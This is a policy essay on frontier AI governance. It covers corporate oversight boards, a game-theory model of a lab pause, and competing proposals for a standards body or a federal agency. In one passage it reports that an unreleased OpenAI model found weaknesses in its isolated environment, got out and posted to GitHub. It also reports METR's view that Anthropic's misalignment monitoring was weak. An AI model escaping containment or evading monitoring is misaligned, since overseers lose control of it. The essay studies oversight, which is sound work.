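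The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, and no court had to overturn their decision. They lost because the company was worth little without its staff, who could leave together. They also weakened their position by not explaining the decision. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that its members had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If employees had heard this on the Friday, some might have supported the board, though perhaps not enough with so much money at stake. A law firm that reviewed the affair concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

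Hassabis could see this as confirmation that boards fail in a crisis. That would be slightly odd, because these directors did act, at considerable personal sacrifice, and everything around them failed. It also matters that they used their most drastic power on the person who ran the company. Employees might have been less angry about a six-month delay to one model.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the non-profit. A safety committee of the non-profit's board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can now stop the company from releasing a model. The commitments give the attorneys general a reason to notice if the company ignores the committee, which is outside support that the board lacked in 2023.

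### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose five trustees can elect some of the company's directors. They hold a special class of shares that carries this right but pays them nothing, and Anthropic says it designed the trust to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The number of directors they could elect grew as Anthropic passed certain dates and fundraising targets, until they had the right to choose a majority of the board.

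The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust exists to serve a purpose, which matches the company's mission. The trustees receive advance notice of certain major actions by the board. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. But the public, which Anthropic's trust is supposed to benefit, can't sue to enforce it, and only the company and some of its long-standing shareholders can.

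Anthropic's trustees can't block the release of a model. If they learned that the company was about to release something dangerous, they could appeal to the directors they had chosen, who could overrule the chief executive, and they could later replace directors who wouldn't listen. This keeps the trustees out of daily business, which they would probably handle badly, but makes them slow to act in an emergency. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic included this provision because the arrangement was experimental.

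In January 2026 the trust added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, as Anthropic (2026) announced. That year it also appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Anthropic praised his experience of getting new medicines safely through regulation, which is relevant, and said he shared its conviction that AI could do a great deal for health care. That is not improper, but a habit of choosing directors who already agree with the company could lead to capture (the steering of an oversight body by those it is meant to oversee) without anyone intending it.

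Nobody outside knows how the trustees would act in a serious conflict with the company, because there hasn't been a public one. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms doesn't show what they would do if the executives wanted to give in. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, led the refusal himself, and there is no public sign that the trustees had to insist on anything. The company's unusual structure may still have helped it hold its position under heavy pressure when its rivals didn't.

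### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads; it doesn't oversee AI models. This section includes it because no other technology company has spent as much on making outside advisers independent.

Meta chose the first four co-chairs of its Oversight Board in 2020 and picked the other early members with them. It put $130 million into a trust that pays the board's costs, and it can't take the money back. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for an unpopular ruling. When the board rules on a post, Meta must comply unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies, but Meta only has to reply publicly, normally within sixty days.

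The most important test came in 2021, after Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely following the attack on the US Capitol. The board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook couldn't leave it open-ended, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook settled on two years. While considering the case, the board sent Facebook 46 questions. The company declined to answer seven, including some about whether its own design had amplified Trump's posts, which was arguably a more important issue than his account.

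The limits of the board's influence became clearer in January 2025, when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. These changes affected far more posts than the board could review. In April the board complained that Meta had made the changes hastily and hadn't said publicly whether it had checked their effect on human rights. Meta has adopted many of the board's recommendations, but its chief executive wanted these changes, and the board commented on them only after Meta had made them.

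An AI council could easily end up with the same division of power. Its decisions might be binding on whether a chatbot may discuss a particular drug, but only advisory on whether the lab should build the next model.

### What went with influence

The table includes the bodies that actually existed, so it leaves out DeepMind's nine-seat board.

| Body | Who appointed it | Who paid | What it could see | What it could block | Who could end it |
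|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, 2015 | DeepMind and Google | Not known | What the founders chose to present | Reportedly decisions about AGI, but it never used the power | DeepMind and Google |
| DeepMind's health panel, 2016–2018 | DeepMind | DeepMind, with unpaid members | Staff, documents and its own audits | Nothing | DeepMind |
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Google | Google | Nothing, since it never met | Nothing | Google |
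| Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | Axon | Axon | Some products in development | Nothing | Axon |
| OpenAI's board in November 2023 | Its own members | OpenAI | Mostly what managers told it | Almost anything, including by dismissing the chief executive | In law, only the board itself |
| Anthropic's trust, 2026 | Anthropic at first, then the trustees | Not clear, but trustees have no financial stake | Notice of certain major board actions | Nothing directly, but it elects directors | A large majority of shareholders |
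| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta and the first co-chairs, then the board and its trustees | A trust that Meta funds | Case files, and answers if Meta gives them | Decisions on single posts | Meta, if it stops adding money |

The boards' formal power doesn't match their influence very well. OpenAI's board had the most power, yet it fired Sam Altman and had to agree to his return within five days. Axon's board had no formal power, but it kept facial recognition out of the company's cameras for several years and helped to halt its plan for Taser-armed drones. Meta's board regularly gets its way, but on small questions where the company gives up little by complying.

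What a company would lose by complying may be a better guide to whether it will follow an oversight body. Axon gave up a product it didn't yet have, and Meta has to give way only on individual posts. Nobody persuaded Google to give up control of DeepMind, or OpenAI's staff to accept the removal of the chief executive who had made their shares valuable. This is discouraging for a council on AGI, since its most important advice would require companies to give up the most.

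Publicity also seems to have helped. Axon's members explained in public why they were leaving, and the company halted the plan they objected to. Meta has to respond publicly to its board's recommendations, which at least makes them awkward to ignore. Turner's proposal for Google stayed in private email and came to nothing. OpenAI's directors are a partial exception, because they acted under wide public attention but wouldn't say what they had seen.

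The bodies that have lasted are also harder to abolish. Google closed its council with a short statement, and DeepMind's health panel disappeared in a reorganisation. Abolishing Anthropic's trust would take a shareholder vote, and Meta would have to withhold money from its board for several years. But survival is weak evidence of influence. A company has little reason to abolish a board that never constrains it, and outsiders would find such a board hard to distinguish from one that the company listens to.

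These cases support only tentative conclusions. The table compares seven bodies across five columns, and even two possible entries per column would give 32 combinations, so most designs are untested. Meta's board combines secure funding, binding rulings and narrow questions, so nobody can tell which matters most. The companies also face different pressures. A maker of police equipment has customers who care about its reputation with city councils, while a frontier lab mostly fears falling behind its competitors.

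The sample is also skewed towards disasters, because journalists write about mass resignations and boardroom coups, while a board that quietly persuades a company to drop a bad idea leaves almost no trace. Hassabis could fairly say the same of an executive who influences decisions from inside the company. The most useful evidence would be a public case in which a lab badly wanted to release a frontier model, outsiders told it not to, and it obeyed, but none of these seven bodies has provided one.

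## What would make anyone obey a council

A lab could agree fully with a council's advice and still ignore it because it expects its rivals to carry on. Truman faced a similar problem when his advisers told him not to build a hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union might build anyway. A simple example shows why good advice can fail here and how much force it would need to succeed.

### Two labs and a pause

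Suppose a council advises two labs to pause work on their next models for a year. Each lab has to decide without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much each lab values each outcome, in arbitrary units.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose two labs each get a payoff of 3 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each lab then does better by racing, whether the other pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). Both therefore race and get 2 each, when pausing together would have given them 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Wiser advice wouldn't help, because the labs already know that a joint pause would be better for both.

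A penalty might help. Suppose inspectors catch a racing lab with probability *q*, and the lab then loses *F* units. A racing lab therefore loses *q* × *F* on average, and will pause only if *q* × *F* is greater than 1. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must be more than 2. If it is 10%, the penalty must be more than 10, which is far more than a lab could gain by racing alone. If inspectors also wrongly punish a pausing lab 10% of the time, pausing also carries an expected loss, so at 50% detection the penalty must be more than 2.5.

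The penalty also has to apply to both labs. If only Lab A faces one, Lab A pauses, Lab B races, and Lab A gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get with no rule. An American lab could therefore sincerely want a rule for everyone and still oppose one that covered only American labs.

Unlike the labs in the example, real labs deal with each other repeatedly, so each can respond to a broken promise by racing from then on. A lab that cheats then gains one unit now and loses one in every later round. If there is at least an even chance after each round that another will follow, the expected losses are at least as large as the gain, and a pause could last without any outside penalty. But each lab would have to see whether the other was cheating. A lab that expected to reach AGI first might also think it would never need its rivals' cooperation again.

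The numbers also cover only outcomes for the labs, not the public, and are based on the assumption that racing alone is good for the racer. If executives came to believe that racing alone seriously risked disaster, they might value it at 2.5 instead of 4. Neither lab would then want to race if it was sure the other would pause. This is the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang describe, and trusted advice is much more useful in a stag hunt because the labs mainly need reassurance about each other. So a council with no power to punish might still achieve something if it could convince the labs that winning the race was dangerous.

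Finally, there are more than two labs, nobody knows the real payoffs, and penalties can come too late. A company that expects to have AGI in three years may not worry about a fine that a court confirms after four years of appeals.

### From publicity to inspection

Publishing a council's advice is the weakest way to get it obeyed. A lab that ignores a public warning may lose some customers or good engineers, but that is a small penalty. Axon's advisers got a project paused by resigning publicly. But publicity does little if most customers want the new model anyway, and governments don't always allow advice to be made public. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets federal officials vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, though Newsday reported that developers could choose whether to take part. The government kept its framework for the reviews confidential, and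 in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates of AI regulation asked Trump to release it. If officials warn a lab privately, the public may never hear about it.

A duty to comply or explain is somewhat stronger. Since the 1990s, British listed companies have had to follow a code of corporate governance or tell their shareholders why they don't. A lab with the same duty would have to follow the council's advice or publish its reasons for refusing. In the pause example, though, the lab has a good reason to refuse, because its rival is still racing. The duty would be more useful if the lab also had to state what would change its mind, such as proof that two named competitors had stopped. The council could then take that condition to the competitors.

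All of this depends on the council knowing what a lab is doing, and published documents may not be enough. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their makers didn't intend. METR assessed this claim in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, not because of the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

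A council that saw only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way of discovering its mistake. Even with the extra material, METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies usually grant reviewers this kind of access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time. A reviewer who wants access to the next release therefore has some reason to be lenient. The three propose multi-year agreements in which each lab promises both money and access, including access to systems it uses only internally, so that it can't quietly withdraw either.

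In the pause example, access that raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50% would cut the necessary penalty from more than 10 to just over 2. But anyone who can see every lab's unreleased models becomes what Nguyen and colleagues call one of the world's "highest-value espionage targets". A council would probably need technical staff and two or three members with security clearance, and the other members would have to rely on their account.

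Governments can also make access to a market depend on following advice. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes one option that needs no new law, in which the government buys AI only from companies that meet approved safety standards. A condition on all sales would affect foreign companies too, and could influence countries that never agreed to it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) compares this to the influence of the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions on medicines many countries rely on heavily. But the condition wouldn't apply to a model that nobody offers for sale, such as one that a foreign army builds for itself.

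A legal veto would forbid a lab to release a model at all. The US government came close to using one in the summer of 2026, without a law written for the purpose. After it froze Anthropic's models, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Axios reported that the public release followed negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. Both companies quickly gave way on products worth a great deal of money, whether or not they thought the government was wise. None of the boards they had set up for themselves had ever won such a concession from a frontier lab.

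Binding labs in rival countries would require a treaty with inspections. Inspectors could find the largest data centres fairly easily, but it would be harder to tell what the computers were working on. Punishing a country that broke the treaty would be harder still. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a class of land-based missiles. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the agreement with a banned missile, and withdrew in 2019 after failing to find a penalty that would make Russia give it up. An AI treaty could fail in the same way even if its inspectors were excellent.

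### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis set out his most detailed plan for governing AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay he published on 14 July 2026. It describes a technical organisation that would test models and doesn't mention a council of wise advisers. He posted it on X as a personal essay, and the DeepMind Institute, which republished it, says its pieces are not Google's official view. However, according to Thomas, Google had proposed a similar structure a month earlier.

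Under the plan, the United States would set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The AI industry would provide most of the money, because good engineers and large-scale testing are expensive. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a mostly independent board that included winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and people from industry, government and the open-source community.

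A company would count as a frontier lab if its models scored highly enough on the body's benchmarks. The body would encourage it to publish technical details of its models, defend itself against hackers, vet important staff and spend enough on safety research. The lab would voluntarily share each new model for review up to thirty days before release. The body would test the model for dangerous skills and deception, and check that people could read its reasoning. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

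Labs would help design the first tests, but Hassabis wants the body to write its own later and keep them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before its maker could offer it in the United States. The rule would cover foreign models and open ones, which anyone can download, but would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. If the dangers grew, the body could take stronger measures, including "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs".

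The wording leaves large gaps. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a lab could hand over a model on Friday and release it on Monday. Kahn describes the period as at least thirty days, which would be much stricter. Hassabis also doesn't say who would decide that the tests were robust enough to become compulsory. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, who understood the practical case for a voluntary start but said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

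Sam Altman and Elon Musk called Hassabis's essay thoughtful, Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, saw merit in it. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to plan. The companies could support the proposal because they want real rules or because they expect these rules to be easy to follow, so their approval doesn't show that the body would restrain them.

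### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA has power over stockbrokers mainly because they can't avoid it. Most firms that trade securities for the public must join it and obey its rules. It can inspect, fine and expel them. As the Cato Institute points out in an analysis of the proposal, a firm that FINRA expels may have to leave the securities business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, reviews FINRA's rules and can change them. A broker who thinks a punishment is unfair can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public regulator. But Hester Peirce, later an SEC commissioner, argued in a 2017 book chapter that it was "not self-regulation after all".

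The SEC was less active at first, because the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. The SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the private bodies' rules and punishments. The Cato Institute expects the same to happen with AI.

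Hassabis's standards body would start without either source of power. A stockbroker who refuses to deal with FINRA loses the right to trade, but a lab that refused a voluntary review would lose only some goodwill. The comparison would hold only if Congress made membership compulsory and put an agency in charge.

Thomas agrees that a full version needs a law, but says the government could do a few things sooner. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among the labs. That would protect them from competition law, which normally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. If a council wanted two labs to pause, they would need the same protection. Otherwise, each lab could cite competition law as a reason to refuse.

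### Capture, hidden models and slowdowns

The most common objection to the standards body is capture. Kahn lists several complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren says it favours the firms that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them occasionally than pay to follow the rules. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms as restricted, it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least thirteen that it thought deserved the label.

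Thomas thinks careful design can prevent most of this. He wants independent governors to outnumber industry ones by two or three. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so it wouldn't rely on payments from a few labs. He also argues that labs will want the rules enforced against their competitors, since some rule will always hurt a rival more than it hurts them.

These answers are only partly convincing. FINRA already has twelve public governors and ten from industry, and people still complain about it. Labs may also want strict enforcement against each other and still agree on easy rules for everyone. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from the history of finance that such bodies can be only part of AI regulation.

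Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that Hassabis would test whether models are dangerous without a plan for what to do if they are. This is a little unfair to the later stage of the proposal, when a model that failed couldn't enter the American market. But failing a test doesn't settle whether the lab may keep the model, continue training it or use it to build the next one. Thomas would add responses to less serious failures, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and leave suspensions and large fines to the government agency. He assumes, as Hassabis seems to, that a lab can usually repair a model, but if nobody knows how, someone has to decide whether to abandon it.

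Hassabis's review also comes before release, so another critic, Eli Tyre, asked whether a lab could avoid it by using a model only internally. This is already a practical problem. In July OpenAI described an unreleased model that was running in an environment cut off from the internet. Kahn reports that it spent an hour finding weaknesses in that environment, got out and posted a result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI stopped using the model until it had better safeguards, but under Hassabis's plan it wouldn't have had to tell anyone. Thomas would make models for internal use pass the tests too. That seems a clear improvement, but it would need inspectors inside the companies, because no release would alert them to an internal model.

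Critics also doubt that the body could enforce a slowdown. Hassabis gives the idea half a sentence and doesn't say how the body would check that labs had slowed down or punish any that hadn't. He has warned of a "race to the bottom" among the labs, as McDowell reported, which is a reason to expect some of them to cheat. Losing the American market would be a heavy penalty for OpenAI or Google, but it wouldn't affect a Chinese lab that sells nothing there and would do little to deter an American lab that expects its secret work to put it years ahead. The body could probably maintain a short pause that the main American labs already wanted. A long pause against their wishes would require inspectors, a law and some agreement with China.

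Other critics think such a body would have too much power. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself violates the US Constitution because its staff enforce federal law without having been appointed as the Constitution requires. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made this argument in court. Judges have so far stopped short of that conclusion. In *Alpine*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast-track procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

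This would affect any private council that wanted a veto over American companies. Courts let private bodies help regulate an industry as long as public officials keep the final say, so the more power a council had to compel companies, the more control the government would need over it. The Cato Institute would leave testing and standards to several specialised private bodies, and have a federal agency make or promptly review any decision to block a model.

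But an agency may not be very independent either. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress had designed to be independent. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concludes that every federal agency except the central bank now answers to the White House. He quotes Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which comes close to relying on a wise ruler alone. Thomas uses the same decision to argue for a private board, because the president couldn't dismiss its members, but the board would still work under an agency whose head the president could dismiss.

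Gadinis offers an example of a private body that gained authority without this problem. In 1973 accountants' organisations set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for twenty-five years it was little more than a club. The SEC then refused to recognise the standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms, and a separate foundation now pays them. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. Governments made them binding one country at a time, and each could first check that the board was independent. The process took decades, though, and companies had less to gain by breaking an accounting rule than an AI lab might have by winning the race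 to build advanced AI.

### Amodei's agency

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed a federal agency that could block AI models from the day it opened. Axios compares the agency to the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly. Anthropic published a detailed framework with the essay.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and AI that speeds up AI research. They would have to publish the results and pay at least one qualified outside evaluator to publish a review of them. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant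 risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation.

In the pause example, the power to block a release matters more than the power to fine. Suppose a lab has revenue of $50 billion and a 50% chance of being caught if it breaks a rule. If it would gain $1 billion by breaking the rule, a fine of just over $2 billion, or about 4% of revenue, is enough to deter it. If it would gain $20 billion by releasing the first model of a new kind, the fine must be more than $40 billion, or 80% of revenue. No court is likely to impose that for a first offence. An order that stops the release prevents the gain, so nobody has to estimate how large it would be.

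OpenAI's own proposal doesn't go as far. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator OpenAI wants couldn't stop a release. Hassabis would eventually make passing the tests compulsory, and Anthropic accepts that policymakers might begin with something lighter, so Hassabis and Amodei differ mainly over what happens in the meantime. Hassabis would have the labs cooperate while the testers learn their job, whereas Amodei thinks the government should already be able to stop a disaster.

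Amodei's approach seems better suited to the risks both men describe, since both expect serious danger within a few years. But it depends more on whoever runs the government. A president who controlled the agency could block a critic's model and approve an ally's. Anthropic says its framework includes safeguards against such misuse. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to protect its lead. Hassabis's plan is open to the same suspicion, because large labs can afford the lawyers and security staff that certification requires.

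### The accord and the talks

Hassabis wanted his standards body running before the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, the American labs have signed a looser agreement. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name his administration now uses for AI in general. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the companies' boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and it mentions possible future laws. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

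Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

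The accord is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Each company hires its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a lab had met a standard that was far too low. Gadinis made a similar point in September, writing that AI had inspectors but no written standard for them to inspect against. Still, the auditors may learn things that outsiders don't know, and a lab that missed a public deadline would have to explain itself to the White House. The accord probably makes detection slightly more likely but leaves the penalty close to zero.

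On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that people must always stay in control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles before a British law on AI, although in September a parliamentary committee had asked for a law. The G20 is a good place to seek an agreement because it includes both the United States and China, but that also makes an agreement hard to reach. Its declarations aren't legally binding.

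The United States and China have also started to talk, agreeing in September to a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent added that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find this in any written statement from the talks.

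Both governments want to be seen agreeing, which is encouraging. But neither could yet accuse the other of breaking the agreement, because nobody has said what human control requires. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target that an AI system has chosen is involved in the decision but might have no real control over it.

### Where a council could attach

None of these arrangements has a place for a council of wise advisers, but most leave open a decision that one could help with. The accord would be the quickest to adapt. The six companies could agree to send their auditors' reports to one council, which would compare them, publish what it safely could and ask for a public reply. A lab with much weaker controls than the others would stand out, which it wouldn't if each report went only to the board of the company that paid for it. This wouldn't need a new law, but any company could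 stop taking part.

A standards body could give a council's members more power. In Thomas's version, technical staff would draft the rules, separate enforcement staff would run the tests and audits, and governors would approve the rules and settle disputes. He therefore thinks governors need judgment, political skill and a willingness to challenge companies, but needn't be the Turing Award winners Hassabis has in mind. He compares them to activist investors more than to eminent academics. If council members took the independent seats, they would gain a staff, access to models and rules that bind the labs. But they would spend much of their time on budgets and appeals, and would have no particular authority to decide what AI should be for.

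Hassabis also doesn't say in his essay who would decide that a slowdown was necessary. Testers can report that a new model deceives them more often than the last one did, but someone has to judge whether the risk justifies asking every lab to stop for six months. A council could make a recommendation. Advisers with no stake in any lab would be better placed to do this than the labs themselves, which would have an interest in the answer.

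An agency like Amodei's could use a council much as the Food and Drug Administration uses its advisory committees. Their outside experts discuss a drug in public and vote on it before officials decide. The law could require the agency to consult the council before it blocked a model or allowed a disputed one, and to explain any disagreement. That requirement would make it harder for a president to punish one company or favour another without anyone noticing. The arrangement would also avoid most of the constitutional problems, because a public official would still give the order.

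Abroad, a council would first need governments to accept its role. If the Manchester Compact includes a duty to disclose incidents, somebody will have to read the reports and decide which ones matter, and smaller countries may prefer a mixed group of advisers to an American agency for this job. The United States and China could ask a few scientists and former officials from both sides to propose what "human control" should mean, for example how long an officer must have to review a target. American and Soviet scientists held similar private discussions at the Pugwash conferences from 1957, which helped lead to limits on nuclear testing. Those scientists could only make suggestions, which their governments adopted when it suited them. Washington and Beijing may also be in no hurry to have anyone define "human control", because a vague phrase leaves them more freedom to act.
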